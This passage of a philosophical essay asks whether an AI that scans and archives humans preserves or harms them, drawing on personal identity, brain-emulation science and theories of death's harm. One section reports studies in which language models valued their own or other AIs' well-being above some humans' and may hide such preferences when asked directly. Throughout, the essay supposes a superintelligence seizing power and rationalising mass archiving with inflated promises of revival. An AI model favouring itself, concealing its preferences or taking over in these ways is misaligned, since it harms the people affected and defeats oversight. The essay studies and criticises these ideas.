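The comparison with the rhino partly applies to people. The chance that there will be humans again in a million years doesn't compensate a woman for what an AI did to her brain, any more than the calf compensates the old rhino. But her scan might contain far more of her than frozen cells contain of the rhino. The rhino shares most of her genome with the rest of her species and nearly all of it with her clone, whereas the woman's memories, habits and plans are hers alone, and an emulation made from her scan would have those memories. Whether they would make the emulation her is a question about personal identity,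 which the fact that a clone is a different animal doesn't settle. A brain scan also leaves out things that the cells keep. It contains no womb or immune system, and perhaps no genome, so it could not restore humans as a biological species by itself.

Valuing information is very different from valuing the people who have it. An assessor who cared only about information might think that the AI had lost almost nothing by archiving the town, apart from whatever its people would have gone on to learn or create. The AI can delete a duplicate file without losing any information. Similarly, if two sisters have nearly the same childhood memories, a scan of the second adds little about their childhood to a scan of the first. But few people would think that one sister's death matters less because the other has the same memories.

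### How current language models trade off lives

Researchers have already asked AI systems to compare the value of human lives. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) gave 23 language models a long series of choices between two possible outcomes. Each prompt asked which outcome the model would prefer and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The main set had 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers also swapped the order of the options and recorded how often the model chose each.

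From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, which is a number showing how strongly the model prefers it. They assumed that the utility of an outcome x varies randomly around an average μ(x) with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ),

where Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

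To find exchange rates, Mazeika and colleagues asked about different numbers of lives and fitted a curve for each country, U(N) = a ln N + b, where N is the number of lives. Setting two countries' curves equal gives the exchange rate between their lives. If a were 1 for both the United States and Japan, and b were 2.3 higher for Japan, one Japanese life would be worth e<sup>2.3</sup>, or about 10, American lives. They report roughly this rate for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. In a separate comparison, GPT-4o valued its own well-being above a middle-class American's, and the well-being of other AIs above that of certain humans. The researchers add that a model may deny such preferences if asked about them directly.

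It isn't clear how literally to take these numbers. On the fitted curve, going from one life to two matters as much as going from a million to two million, which few people would defend. The method also assumes that lives have an exchange rate. Someone who agreed with Kant that a person has no equivalent would still have to answer "A" or "B", and the researchers could calculate an exchange rate from her answers.

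In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the experiment with five models and 50 outcomes, but varied the task the model was doing when it chose. The model either had no particular task or was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between contexts, but about 61% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. For the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions when writing the video blog script, and for none in the other contexts.

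The surrounding task mattered more here than the wording of the question, which critics sometimes say changes such answers. In a related experiment, Trhlik and colleagues asked models to compare countries, for example on which had the more interesting culture. For one model, rewording the prompt changed the answers significantly in 10% of tests, while changing the task did so in 37%. In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026), however, models' answers varied with the format of the question, and the models accepted limits on human rights more often in Chinese and Hindi than in English and Spanish.

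Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, replicated the finding of coherent preferences in seven newer models. Utilities fitted to the models' choices predicted about 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then tested whether the models would do better work for outcomes they preferred. They told each model that if its essay, grant abstract, incident report or translation won a competition, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving lives in a certain country. A panel of other language models compared the results without being told what was at stake. Leaving out ties, the panel chose the work done for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. When the researchers simply urged the models to make an effort, the panel chose the resulting work about 77% of the time.

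This is good evidence that the models don't try harder for the outcomes they choose in the survey, but an AI that had seized power might not need to. A nurse can work equally hard for every patient and still save a child before an old man if she can save only one. Zhou and Ackerman cite earlier work in which models' preferences matched the donations they recommended and which requests they refused. So the preferences might have more effect when a model chooses between people than when it writes an essay.

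Even so, the preferences measured in current models are weak evidence about future systems, partly because developers can change them fairly easily. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a small model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly rose from about 73% to 91%. They also found that more capable models tended to have more coherent preferences and to resemble each other more, which is some reason to expect later systems to have stable preferences of some kind. But a superintelligence might be trained very differently from GPT-4o, and it might revise the goals its training gave it. Even for a current model, the rate at which it trades human lives against money or other lives doesn't show whether it would accept a stored scan in place of a living person.

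## Does a stored brain scan preserve the person?

A stored scan could fail to preserve a person in two ways. It might leave out something the person's mind depended on, so that nobody could rebuild that mind. Or it might leave out nothing, but the mind built from it might still be a different person who remembered the original person's life. Experiments might settle whether a scan captures enough, but they couldn't settle whether the new mind was the original person, because a perfect emulation would say it was whether or not that was true.

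### What a scan would have to record

A human brain contains about 86 billion neurons, which pass signals to each other at junctions called synapses. A complete map of these connections is a connectome. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, explain that a connectome alone would not be enough to build a working model of someone's brain, because the model would also need to include how strongly each synapse passes on a signal and how readily each neuron fires. Both depend on molecules, such as the receptors at each synapse, and the electron microscopes used to make nearly all existing connectomes reveal little about these molecules. A faithful model might also need to include things such as hormones, the cells that support neurons, and the rules by which synapses change when someone learns. Nobody yet knows which of these details matter.

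Zanichelli and colleagues use the word "emulation" only for a model that reproduces both the brain's internal processes and the resulting behaviour. They contrast it with a language model trained on a man's diary, which could imitate his style and opinions but would probably invent an answer if asked about a childhood event that the diary left out. An emulation would remember the event or report that it couldn't. This makes it hard to see how an AI that kept only records could bring anyone back. Chalmers may be right that a superintelligence could go a long way toward reconstructing a person from videos and letters, but it would still have to guess what happened to the man one summer when he was six if nothing in the records depended on it.

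The best guide to how much data a brain scan would need is a small piece of human cortex. Shapson-Coe, Berger and colleagues (2024), in *A petavoxel fragment of human cerebral cortex reconstructed at nanoscale resolution*, mapped a cubic millimetre that surgeons had removed to reach the source of a patient's epilepsy. It contained about 57,000 cells and 150 million synapses, and the data came to 1.4 petabytes, or 1.4 million gigabytes. An adult brain usually has a volume of 1,000 to 1,400 cubic centimetres. The middle of that range is 1.2 million cubic millimetres, which gives

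1.4 petabytes × 1,200,000 = 1.68 million petabytes, or about 1.7 zettabytes.

Both inputs to the 1.7-zettabyte estimate are approximate. The sample was about 1.05 cubic millimetres rather than exactly one, and correcting for this lowers the estimate to 1.6 zettabytes. Normal variation in brain size gives a range of 1.4 to 2.0. The resolution of the images matters more. Google's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (2021) reports a resolution of 4 nanometres, though the slices were tens of nanometres thick. Zanichelli and colleagues instead imagine dividing the whole brain into cubes 10 nanometres wide and using two bytes for each, which comes to between 2 and 2.8 zettabytes. Cubes 25 nanometres wide would need about a fifteenth as much storage. So 1.7 zettabytes is a reasonable estimate for a scan of the same quality as Google's, but it doesn't establish how detailed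 a scan must be to preserve a mind.

Nearly all of this data is pictures. If an AI worked out the connections and used 100 bytes to describe each of the brain's 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses, the list would take up only 10 to 100 petabytes. The AI could then delete the pictures to save space, but it would lose everything it hadn't put on the list. If the woman's memories depended on some detail it left out, it would have destroyed them.

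For human researchers, turning the pictures into a map is a bigger problem than storing them. Experts spent more than three and a half hours correcting the computer's tracing of each neuron in the cortex sample, and the first release included only 104 fully checked cells. At that rate, a whole brain would take about 150 million years of full-time work. Software is quickly reducing this work. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 estimate that mapping a mouse brain would take up to 17 years and cost billions of dollars, mostly for human checking. It suggests the job could now be done in about five years for $100 million, thanks partly to an AI tool that checks the tracing. A superintelligence would presumably find the mapping easy.

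A superintelligence might have more trouble scanning someone without killing her. Researchers make connectomes from dead tissue, but they can record activity only in a living brain. An fMRI scanner covers the whole brain but averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons, while implanted electrodes can pick out single neurons but reach only a few thousand at best. Zanichelli and colleagues think this trade-off is fundamental, and that nobody will ever record every neuron in a living human brain. If they are right, an AI may never be able to copy a sleeping woman's mind from outside her skull. But they are judging by known methods, and a superintelligence might find others.

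### What neuroscientists expect

A scan of a dead brain can preserve memories only if they depend on the brain's structure rather than its activity. There is good evidence that long-term memories do. In some operations, surgeons cool a patient and stop her circulation until her brain has no measurable electrical activity, yet she keeps her memories. It is less clear which parts of the structure matter. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019), in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?*, report wide support for the view that synapses store memories, but say conclusive evidence is still missing.

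Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, surveyed 312 neuroscientists about this in 2024. The sample included 33 specialists in the physical traces of memory and 279 people listed in the programmes of a computational neuroscience conference. Some questions concerned aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, which fixes brain tissue with chemicals and then stores it at a very low temperature. Participants had to assume the procedure had gone perfectly.

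| Claim | Response |
|---|---|
| Long-term memories lie mainly in neurons' connections and synaptic strengths | 70.5% agreed |
| A snapshot of a brain's structure, including its molecules, would be enough to read at least one specific memory | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| A preserved brain would keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories | Median probability 41% |
| Someone could in theory make an emulation with the original's long-term memories, using the brain's structure and recordings from other members of the species | Median probability 40% |
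| The same, with recordings from that individual's own brain as well | Median probability 62% |

Participants disagreed sharply. Their answers about decoding memories clustered around 75% and around 10%, so relatively few people gave answers near the median. The median for an emulation was oddly about the same as for decoding some memories, even though an emulation would need far more information. Participants may have understood "emulation" in quite different ways. The memory specialists were more doubtful about decoding, with a median of 30% against 50% for the others, but there were so few specialists that this difference could easily be chance.

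Only 12% of the specialists and 7% of the others replied, but the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so enthusiasts for preserving brains had no special reason to answer. The researchers aren't neutral either. One works for the European Biostasis Foundation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston says in Clearer Thinking's *Should we try to live forever?* (2025) that he would put the probability of an emulation above 40%. He also says that preserving a brain is much easier than reviving anyone, but that it will be hard to check whether the preservation worked until somebody revives a brain.

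The median participant gave a 50% chance that the first worm emulation would exist by 2045, the first mouse emulation by 2065 and the first human emulation by 2125. In March 2026, the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fruit fly. Its virtual fly walks, cleans its head with its front legs, turns toward a smell and eats. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), an article in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, examines how much of this behavior comes from the measured structure of a fly's brain and how much the engineers added.

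The article explains how a connectome becomes a model by describing an earlier model that a Berkeley group published in 2024. The finished map of an adult fly's brain has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses. To turn a map of this kind into a model, the researchers set the strength of each connection by counting its synapses, and used another computer model's predictions to decide which chemical signal each synapse used. They gave every neuron the same firing threshold because nobody can measure every neuron's threshold. When they switched on the model's sugar-detecting neurons, activity spread to the neuron that makes a fly extend its proboscis to feed. Tests on living flies confirmed some, but not all, of the model's other predictions.

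This is impressive, but it's poor evidence that a scan can preserve an individual. As Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out, feeding is an instinct, and any healthy fly would do the same. But flies also have individual habits and memories. Zanichelli and colleagues report that genetically identical flies can have different preferences for turning left or right that last for days, and that flies remember being rejected by a mate. A better test would be to scan the brain of a fly that usually turned left and see whether the emulation did too. If an AI scanned a violinist and the emulation could walk and talk but couldn't remember her children, the AI would have preserved a human, but not that particular person.

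### Would the new mind be the same person?

Even if a scan captures everything relevant and emulations are conscious, one could still doubt that the emulation is the person whose brain the AI scanned. Two new copies of a novel are exactly alike, but they are two books. Philosophers who ask whether someone survives uploading want to know whether she and the emulation are one and the same, which requires more than being exactly alike.

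One view is that people are living organisms. Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Would You Survive Brain Twinning?* applies it to a dying patient, C, whose consciousness is transferred to an artificial brain before his relatives bury his body. If C is an organism, he is in the grave, and the artificial mind only thinks as he did. All three destructive cases are then deaths, however soon the AI runs the scan. This view is simple, but it fits badly with the common belief that a person has died once her consciousness has irreversibly ended, even if her heart is still beating.

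On a psychological view, a person continues as long as her memories, plans and character do, with each stage growing out of the one before. In *From Carbon to Silicon*, Taveira (2025) imagines a patient dying after a car crash. Her doctors can scan her brain and have a supercomputer control a new body, or attempt a dangerous transplant of her brain into another body. Taveira argues that she should choose the scan because it preserves her psychology, which makes her who she is. But if both procedures were equally safe, many people would presumably prefer the transplant, which suggests they think keeping the brain matters at least somewhat.

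The pattern view goes further and identifies a person with a pattern of information processing. Gäb's *Should You Upload Your Mind?* illustrates this with the sentence "Roses are red", which remains the same sentence in ink, speech or Morse code. On this view, a mind could likewise move from neurons to a computer without losing anything. If an AI happened to generate a file that exactly matched the mind of a woman it had never scanned, the pattern view would seem to imply that the AI had preserved her, but a psychological theorist could deny this because the file had no connection with her.

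If a person is an immaterial soul, a scanner can't record her. To defend uploading, a believer in souls would have to explain how the soul gets from the brain into the computer. Brown (2024), in *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?*, thinks any such explanation requires implausible assumptions, while noting that belief in souls can seem to support uploading because it separates the mind from the body. A soul might also go on to an afterlife, in which case the person would survive whether or not she had been archived.

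Brenner (2024), in *Personal Ontology and Life after Death, Part 2*, doubts that uploading could move anyone into a computer, whichever account of what people are is correct. Photocopying a letter doesn't move the letter into the copy. This seems a good objection if a person is a particular thing. It's weaker against the pattern view, on which a person is more like the letter's wording, which is in both places. But that view implies that a person could also be in two places at once.

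### One scan and two emulations

Suppose an AI scans a piano teacher's brain from outside her skull, and she goes home unharmed. The AI then uses the scan to run two emulations of her, one in a simulated Lisbon and one in a simulated Oslo. Both remember her first piano lesson, and each is certain that it is the piano teacher.

The Lisbon and Oslo emulations can't both be the teacher. If they were, they would be the same emulation, but the AI could delete one and leave the other running, so there must be two. The Uehiro Oxford Institute makes the same argument about C and compares him to an embryo that splits into identical twins. Since neither emulation has a better claim than the other, it seems that neither is the teacher. This is easy to accept while the teacher herself is still alive.

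Now suppose the scan destroyed her brain. The emulations are the same as before and still can't both be her, so it seems that she has died. But if the AI had run only the Lisbon emulation, there would have been no other candidate for being her, and a psychological theorist could say that she had survived.

Brown accepts this result. He defends the closest continuer view, on which the later being that most closely continues a person is that person, provided it is close enough and has no equal rival. While the teacher is alive, she is her own closest continuer. If the scan destroys her brain and the AI runs one emulation, the emulation is her closest continuer. This matches what many people think about each case, but it makes her survival depend on events that seem to have nothing to do with her. Suppose the AI runs the Lisbon emulation on Earth and sells a copy of the file to aliens a thousand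 light years away. On Brown's view, the teacher is dead if the aliens start an emulation at the same moment, but alive in Lisbon if they never run the file, even though nothing in Lisbon is any different.

A pattern theorist could say that both emulations are the teacher, just as two copies of *Middlemarch* are both *Middlemarch*. But their patterns differ once one emulation has seen Lisbon and the other has seen Oslo. If the AI were about to delete the Oslo emulation, she would take little comfort in being told that the Lisbon emulation was also her.

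The philosopher Derek Parfit concludes from cases like these that identity isn't what matters in survival. Suppose the teacher would have been content to go on as the Lisbon emulation alone. Starting another in Oslo does nothing to the first, so it can't be as bad for her as death. She has reason to care whether somebody in the future will have her memories, plans and character, and both emulations will, even if neither is strictly her.

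This is persuasive when the original is gone, but less so when she is still alive. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit imagines that a machine has made a copy of him on Mars and damaged his heart in the process, so that he will die within a few days. He thinks dying this way would be about as good as ordinary survival, because the copy will carry on his life. But if an AI scanned the piano teacher on Monday, started an emulation on Tuesday and told her it would kill her on Thursday, she would probably still be terrified, and it's hard to believe she would be mistaken.

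On every view, the original person carries on as before if the AI keeps only records or makes a scan that leaves them alive. The views differ on destructive scans, and the cases shown here assume that the AI runs at most one emulation.

| View | Run at once | Revived long afterwards | Never run |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person is an organism | She dies | She dies | She dies |
| A person continues through her psychology | She survives, if copying her memories preserves the connection | She survives, if the connection can have a gap | Her mental life stops |
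| A person is a pattern | She survives | She survives | Disputed |
| A person is a soul | The scan makes no difference to what happens to her soul | The same | The same |
| Identity isn't what matters (Parfit) | What matters continues | What matters continues, after a gap | Nothing that matters continues |

### Gradual uploading

The strongest case for surviving an upload depends on doing it slowly. Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of a man's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. After the first month, he has the same memories and goes to the same office, and it would be strange to say that he had died. Each later month changes no more than the first. After a hundred months his brain is entirely artificial, but there was no month in which he died, so it seems that he has survived.

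If the man survives when the replacement takes a hundred months, he should presumably survive when it takes a hundred hours, or a hundred seconds. At the limit, the machine destroys and replaces his whole brain at once, which looks much like destructive uploading.

Opponents reply that destructive copying only produces a successor. If a scan leaves the piano teacher alive, they argue, the emulation clearly isn't her. A destructive scan makes the emulation in the same way but also kills her, and killing her can't turn someone else into her. In gradual uploading, by contrast, each new part joins a mind that keeps working throughout. If this difference matters, there must be some speed above which gradual uploading no longer preserves her, even if nobody can say what it is.

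The argument from small steps also needs caution, because removing one grain from a heap of sand leaves a heap, but removing grains repeatedly eventually does not. Even so, gradual uploading seems more likely to preserve a person than destructive copying, and Chalmers thinks so too. The Uehiro Oxford Institute describes a possible alternative from the neuroscientist Masataka Watanabe. Surgeons would separate the two halves of a patient's brain, connect each half to an artificial one, wait for his consciousness to spread across both, and then join the artificial halves together. This might keep his consciousness continuous, but it would result in three minds, one in each half of his own brain and one in the joined artificial halves. That would raise the problem of the piano teacher again.

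The 2020 PhilPapers survey of philosophers, which Dung cites on moral realism, also asked about a person whose brain is replaced by a digital emulation. A little over half of the respondents accepted or leaned toward the view that this would be death, and a little over a quarter chose survival. The question didn't say whether the replacement was gradual, so it would have been hard to answer for someone who thought only gradual replacement preserves the person. But an AI that wanted an archive would have little use for gradual replacement, which produces a running mind rather than a file.

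Gäb thinks that nobody can know who is right. He argues that someone who wonders whether she will survive is asking whether certain future experiences will be hers, not whether her memories or patterns will continue. He believes that this question has a definite answer, but we have no theory of what makes an experience belong to one person and not another. The emulation's own testimony wouldn't help, because it would feel that it was her either way. He still recommends uploading for dying people, since they have nothing to lose. That advice doesn't apply to a healthy woman whom an AI wants to scan, because she would lose the rest of her life if the pessimists are right.

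### Is an unrun scan a person?

If an AI destroys the piano teacher's brain, stores the scan and never runs it, the file doesn't seem to be a person, even if the pattern view is correct. As Gäb describes that view, a mind is a pattern of information processing, and a stored file processes nothing. Someone could answer that the teacher is the pattern in the abstract, which exists whether or not anything runs it. But then nobody would need an archive to survive. The pattern of a medieval farmer's mind would also exist in the abstract, although no one ever recorded it, and most of us are confident that the farmer is dead.

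More plausibly, the file is a paused person. A patient whose brain goes quiet during surgery is paused in a similar way, and nobody thinks she dies on the table and a successor wakes up. In the Clearer Thinking interview, Zeleznikow-Johnston describes preservation as stopping a dying person from becoming dead "in an absolute sense", meaning with no possibility of revival. By that standard, the teacher isn't dead as long as someone could run her scan.

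But the surgical patient still has her brain, and there is only one of her to wake up. Much the same would be true of a brain in amber. A file is different because anyone can copy it. If the AI keeps ten backups of the teacher's scan, it doesn't seem to have ten paused people, and deleting nine of them wouldn't kill nine people. The view that there is one paused person with ten backups is harder to defend if the AI then starts an emulation from each backup, because there would be ten people with equally good claims to be the one it had paused.

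A raw scan consists of pictures of dead tissue, so it is also much further from a working mind than the word "paused" suggests. Before anyone could have an experience, the AI would have to trace the neurons, estimate the strength of the synapses, and fill the gaps with measurements from other brains. It might also have to build a simulated body. By contrast, an emulation saved to a file while running would only need restarting. If emulations can be people, it is fairly reasonable to call that saved emulation a paused person, but a scan that has never run is better described as the means to make one.

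The pattern theorist can accept this and still say that the teacher would survive if the AI eventually ran her scan. When chess players adjourn for the night, they write down the position, and if they set it up on a different board the next morning, they are continuing the same game. The written record isn't a game, though, and nobody is playing overnight. If the players never return, the game ended when they left, even though someone could still set up the pieces from the record. Similarly, the teacher's life could resume if the AI ran her scan after a million years, but if it never did, her life ended in the scanner.

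## If the scan is never run, is the person harmed?

If an AI destroys the piano teacher's brain and never runs the scan, she doesn't suffer in storage, because a file that nobody runs can't be bored or lonely. So if storage harms her, it must be because of what she misses. Most philosophers who write about death think missing a good life can be a serious harm, even to someone who never notices.

### What death takes away

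Thomas Nagel gave the standard explanation in his 1970 essay "Death". Dying is bad for a person because she would otherwise have gone on to have a good life. Philosophers call this the deprivation account, and it fits in a short formula:

harm of dying = value of the life she would have had − value of the life she gets

The value of a life here is everything in it that is good for the person living it, minus everything that is bad for them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) illustrates this with Hilda, who dies painlessly at 25. Had she lived, she would have prospered for 25 years and then suffered for five. If a good year counts as 1 and a bad year as −1, the years she loses would have had a net value of 20, so dying at 25 is bad for her. If the 25 years would have been bad and only the last five good, their net value would have been −20, and dying at 25 would be good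 for her.

Suppose the teacher had 40 good years ahead of her. If the AI destroys her brain and leaves the scan in storage forever, she loses all 40, as if she had died in a car crash. The scan doesn't reduce the loss, because it never adds a good day to her life. Nagel thinks almost everyone would be indifferent between dying now and falling into a coma, then dying twenty years later without waking up. An archive that nobody ever runs is like the coma, however long the AI maintains it. Whether the teacher is dead or only paused therefore matters less than one might expect, because she loses the same 40 years if the pause never ends.

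Bradley (2020), in *How Bad Is Death?*, points out that on the deprivation account, the badness of a death need not depend on how good the person's life had been. An AI therefore couldn't excuse itself by saying that the teacher had already had a wonderful life. It could only point out that she had less to lose because she was old or ill.

Reviewing Ben Bradley's *Well-being and Death*, Luper (2009) writes that nearly everyone agrees that death harms people by depriving them of goods, but they disagree about which goods. Bradley thinks that only pleasure makes a life go well. If achievement counts too, an archive might reduce the teacher's loss. An AI that found an unfinished sonata in her scan and completed it might make her years of work on it more worthwhile, although she would never hear it.

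Other people might benefit from an unrun scan much more than the person scanned would. *Good to Die* distinguishes what is bad for the person who dies from what is bad for everyone else, and observes that a poet's death might be bad for the world even if nobody grieved. If an AI could read a dead poet's unwritten poems from his scan, the archive might spare the world much of that loss without giving him any more life.

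### Epicurus's objection

The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us. He thought that only pleasant and painful experiences are good or bad in themselves, and that anything else is good or bad for us only if it causes them. Being dead causes none, because a dead person no longer exists to have them. Epicurus could say that any fear the AI caused the teacher before scanning her was bad for her, but if it scanned her in her sleep, he would have to say that she lost nothing.

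Nagel replies that things can also be good or bad for us because of the experiences they prevent. A sedative is good for a surgical patient because it prevents pain, not because being unconscious is pleasant. A sedative that made a man sleep through his daughter's wedding would be bad for him because it would prevent his joy.

This seems right, but the man at least wakes up afterwards. Epicurus could ask when the teacher is worse off. While she is alive, the AI hasn't scanned her yet, and once it has, there may be nobody left to be worse off. Philosophers have given several answers:

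| Answer | When death makes her worse off | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| George Pitcher | While she is alive and wants things that her death will prevent | It seems odd that a future event could already make her worse off |
| Bradley (2009), in *Well-being and death* | After she dies, at the times when she would have been living well | A corpse doesn't seem to have any level of well-being, even zero |
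| Fred Feldman | At no particular time | If she is never worse off at any moment, some people doubt that she is worse off at all |

Feldman's answer seems the best. The formula compares two whole lives, and a life that ends at 45 can be worse than one that ends at 85 even if there is no moment at which it becomes worse. If the teacher still exists in storage as a paused person, Bradley's answer also becomes easier to defend, because she exists during the years she misses and so can be worse off then.

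Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, added that we don't mind the ages before our birth, so we shouldn't mind the ages after our death. The encyclopedia article answers that death stops a good life from continuing, while birth starts one. It accepts that if machines could take us apart and later rebuild us, we wouldn't be very upset about the gaps. If revival is survival, then, the teacher might lose little from a million years in storage followed by 40 good years, but she would lose everything if the AI deleted her file after a day. The harm comes from never returning, so nobody can tell how large it is while she is in storage.

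The deprivation account also has critics who don't side with Epicurus. Rubio (2021) argues that its flaws affect every view on which death is bad only because of what it brings about or prevents, and that views on which death is bad in itself are inadequate too. One well-known problem is that the deprivation account seems to count too many things as harms. A man would have a better life if he were a genius, but it would be strange to say that being ordinary harms him. Similarly, if a stranger dies of a stroke just before handing the man a winning lottery ticket, the man misses a fortune, but the stroke doesn't seem to have harmed him.

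Nagel suggests that missing a good might be a misfortune only if there was a realistic possibility of having it. The teacher's 40 years meet this condition, since she would have had them if the AI had left her alone. A later revival might not meet it. If the chance that anyone would ever run her scan was one in a billion, deleting the file would be more like the stroke. But if the AI could revive her whenever it liked, using a negligible share of its resources, her return would be a realistic possibility. Leaving her in storage would then be more like leaving a patient in a coma when a cure is available.

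### What she was living for

Bernard Williams adds that only some desires give people a reason to go on living. A woman who wants to die may still want to eat well while she is alive, but this gives her no reason to stay alive. A father who wants to give his daughter a good start in life does have such a reason, because he can help her only if he survives. Williams calls desires like the father's "categorical" and thinks a death that frustrates them is a misfortune.

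This makes it harder for revival to make up for archiving. Suppose the teacher wanted to see her son grow up. If the AI revived her in ten thousand years, when he was long dead, she might have a pleasant life, but the AI would still have frustrated the desire that most made her want to live. If it had archived her son too and revived them together, she might get much of what she wanted, but she would get none of it if their scans were never run.

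An AI might try to avoid the harm by persuading people to stop wanting anything that death could prevent. The teacher could learn to want her son to do well without wanting to be there. The encyclopedia article considers people trying this strategy on themselves and argues that it would backfire. Someone who gave up all such desires would also lose the good of having and fulfilling them, which would be as bad for her as the harm she was trying to avoid.

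Jeff McMahan's *The Ethics of Killing* (2002) gives another reason why the number of lost years might not measure the harm. He thinks a person's present interest in a future good depends on how large the good is and on how closely her present mind is connected to the mind that will enjoy it. This would explain why many people think death is worse for a twenty-year-old than for a newborn, although the newborn loses more years. The newborn can't anticipate those years and, if it lived, would remember nothing of the present.

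The teacher's connection to her next few years is very strong. If the AI revived her after a million years, her connection to the first day of her new life might be almost as strong, since she would wake up with the same memories and plans. But if the new life lasted a thousand years, she might eventually remember almost nothing of her old one. On McMahan's view, she now has only a weak interest in what happens in the ninth century of that life.

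Williams doubted that a very long life could stay desirable. He thought that anyone who lived long enough would run out of categorical desires and become terribly bored. If they acquired completely new ones, he thought, their present self would have little reason to look forward to that later life. Nagel and others answer that people can change their interests gradually without losing their reason to live. That seems right for at least some people. A woman who spent a century on music and the next on botany might have a very good second century, even if the prospect meant little to her when she took up music.

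### Left alone or destroyed?

The deprivation account requires a comparison with what would otherwise have happened. If the AI would otherwise have left the teacher alone, scanning her and never running the scan deprives her of 40 good years. If it would otherwise have burned her body for fuel, scanning her first deprives her of nothing more, and she may gain a small chance of coming back.

Which comparison is fair depends partly on who created the danger. Imagine a man who pushes a stranger into a river and then throws her a rope. Throwing the rope is better for her than leaving her to drown, and he ought to do it. But he can't claim to have done her a favour overall, because she wouldn't have needed the rope if he hadn't pushed her. An AI that made the Earth uninhabitable and then scanned everyone would be in the same position. The comparison with destruction would give it a reason to make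 the scans once it could no longer stop the damage, but wouldn't justify causing the damage.

If a plague were about to kill everyone, and the AI had nothing to do with it and couldn't cure it, the AI would be more like a passer-by with a rope. If the AI could have cured a person, the fair comparison would include the 40 years she would have had after the cure. Greenblatt estimates that sheltering people would require little more of an AI than scanning them. If he is right, an AI could rarely claim that a scan was the best it could do.

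The formula also goes wrong when there is more than one threat. Suppose two AIs are competing for the Earth, and the first destroys the teacher's brain an hour before the second would have killed her anyway. Compared with what would otherwise have happened, the first AI deprives her of only an hour of life. The second AI did nothing to her. So neither AI seems to have seriously harmed her, although she has lost 40 years. A hitman could make the same argument if his client had hired a second hitman as a backup, and nobody would accept it.

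Unruh distinguishes between being in a harmed state and being responsible for one. The teacher is in a harmed state because she has lost 40 good years, and the AI that took her brain apart put her in that state. What the other AI would have done might affect how much she would have gained if the first had spared her, but the first AI is still responsible for her harmed state.

An AI might also claim that archiving people was a kindness because life after the takeover would have been so bad. If the teacher would have faced 40 years of hunger and fear, the formula does imply that missing them was good for her. But if the AI caused the hunger and fear, its case is the same as that of the man with the rope.

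### A small chance of a very long life

So far the scan has stayed in storage forever. At the time of scanning, nobody may know whether it will, so the teacher's prospects include some chance of revival. Assume that revival would be survival, that each good year counts as 1, and that there is a 5% chance of her waking up to 1,000 good years. Her expected value is then

0.05 × 1,000 = 50,

which is 10 more than the 40 years she would have had if the AI had left her alone.

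If there is also a 1% chance that someone revives her into a terrible life worth −5,000, the expected value falls by 50, from a gain of 10 to a loss of 40.

| What happens to the teacher | Expected value of her future | Compared with being left alone | Compared with being destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI leaves her alone | 40 | 0 | +40 |
| The AI scans her, and nobody can ever run the scan | 0 | −40 | 0 |
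| The AI scans her, with a 5% chance of 1,000 good years | 50 | +10 | +50 |
| The same, with a further 1% chance of a life worth −5,000 | 0 | −40 | 0 |

On these figures, the final gamble, a file that nobody can ever open, and being destroyed all have the same expected value. Many people would still prefer being destroyed to the gamble, because they give a 1% chance of something dreadful more weight than it has in that calculation.

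Even the favourable gamble would probably harm the teacher, because in 95 cases out of 100 she never wakes up and has lost 40 years. The chance of waking up gives her nothing if she never does. Similarly, a man who swaps his house for a lottery ticket with a slightly higher expected value may have made a reasonable bet, but he has lost his house if the ticket loses.

The 5% is also very hard to estimate. Suppose there is a 40% chance that a scan captures enough to rebuild her mind, a 50% chance that the file survives, and a 25% chance that somebody who has the file revives her into a good life. Multiplying these gives 5%. The 40% is close to the median estimate that neuroscientists in Zeleznikow-Johnston's survey gave for emulation from a preserved brain, but the other two numbers are guesses. If the chance of revival into a good life were 15%, the overall chance would be 3%, and an expected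 gain of 10 would become an expected loss of 10.

It is much easier to change the answer by promising a longer life than by making revival likelier. If the promise is 1,000 good years, the gamble beats being left alone only if the chance of revival is above 4%, but for a million good years, a chance of just over 0.004% is enough. An AI could therefore justify scanning any healthy person by promising her a long enough life, even if it almost certainly wouldn't keep the promise. Philosophers call a similar problem "Pascal's mugging", in which an unarmed stranger asks for someone's wallet and promises an astronomical reward. However unlikely he is to keep his promise, he can always name a reward large enough to make the expected value favourable.

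A small chance of a terrible life matters just as much. In the example, a 0.2% chance of a life worth −5,000 cancels the expected gain of 10. Nobody can tell a 0.1% chance of this from a 0.3% chance, so nobody can tell whether the gamble is good or bad for her. When the answer depends on numbers this uncertain, it seems more sensible to give most weight to the 40 years, the only part of the calculation anyone knows much about.

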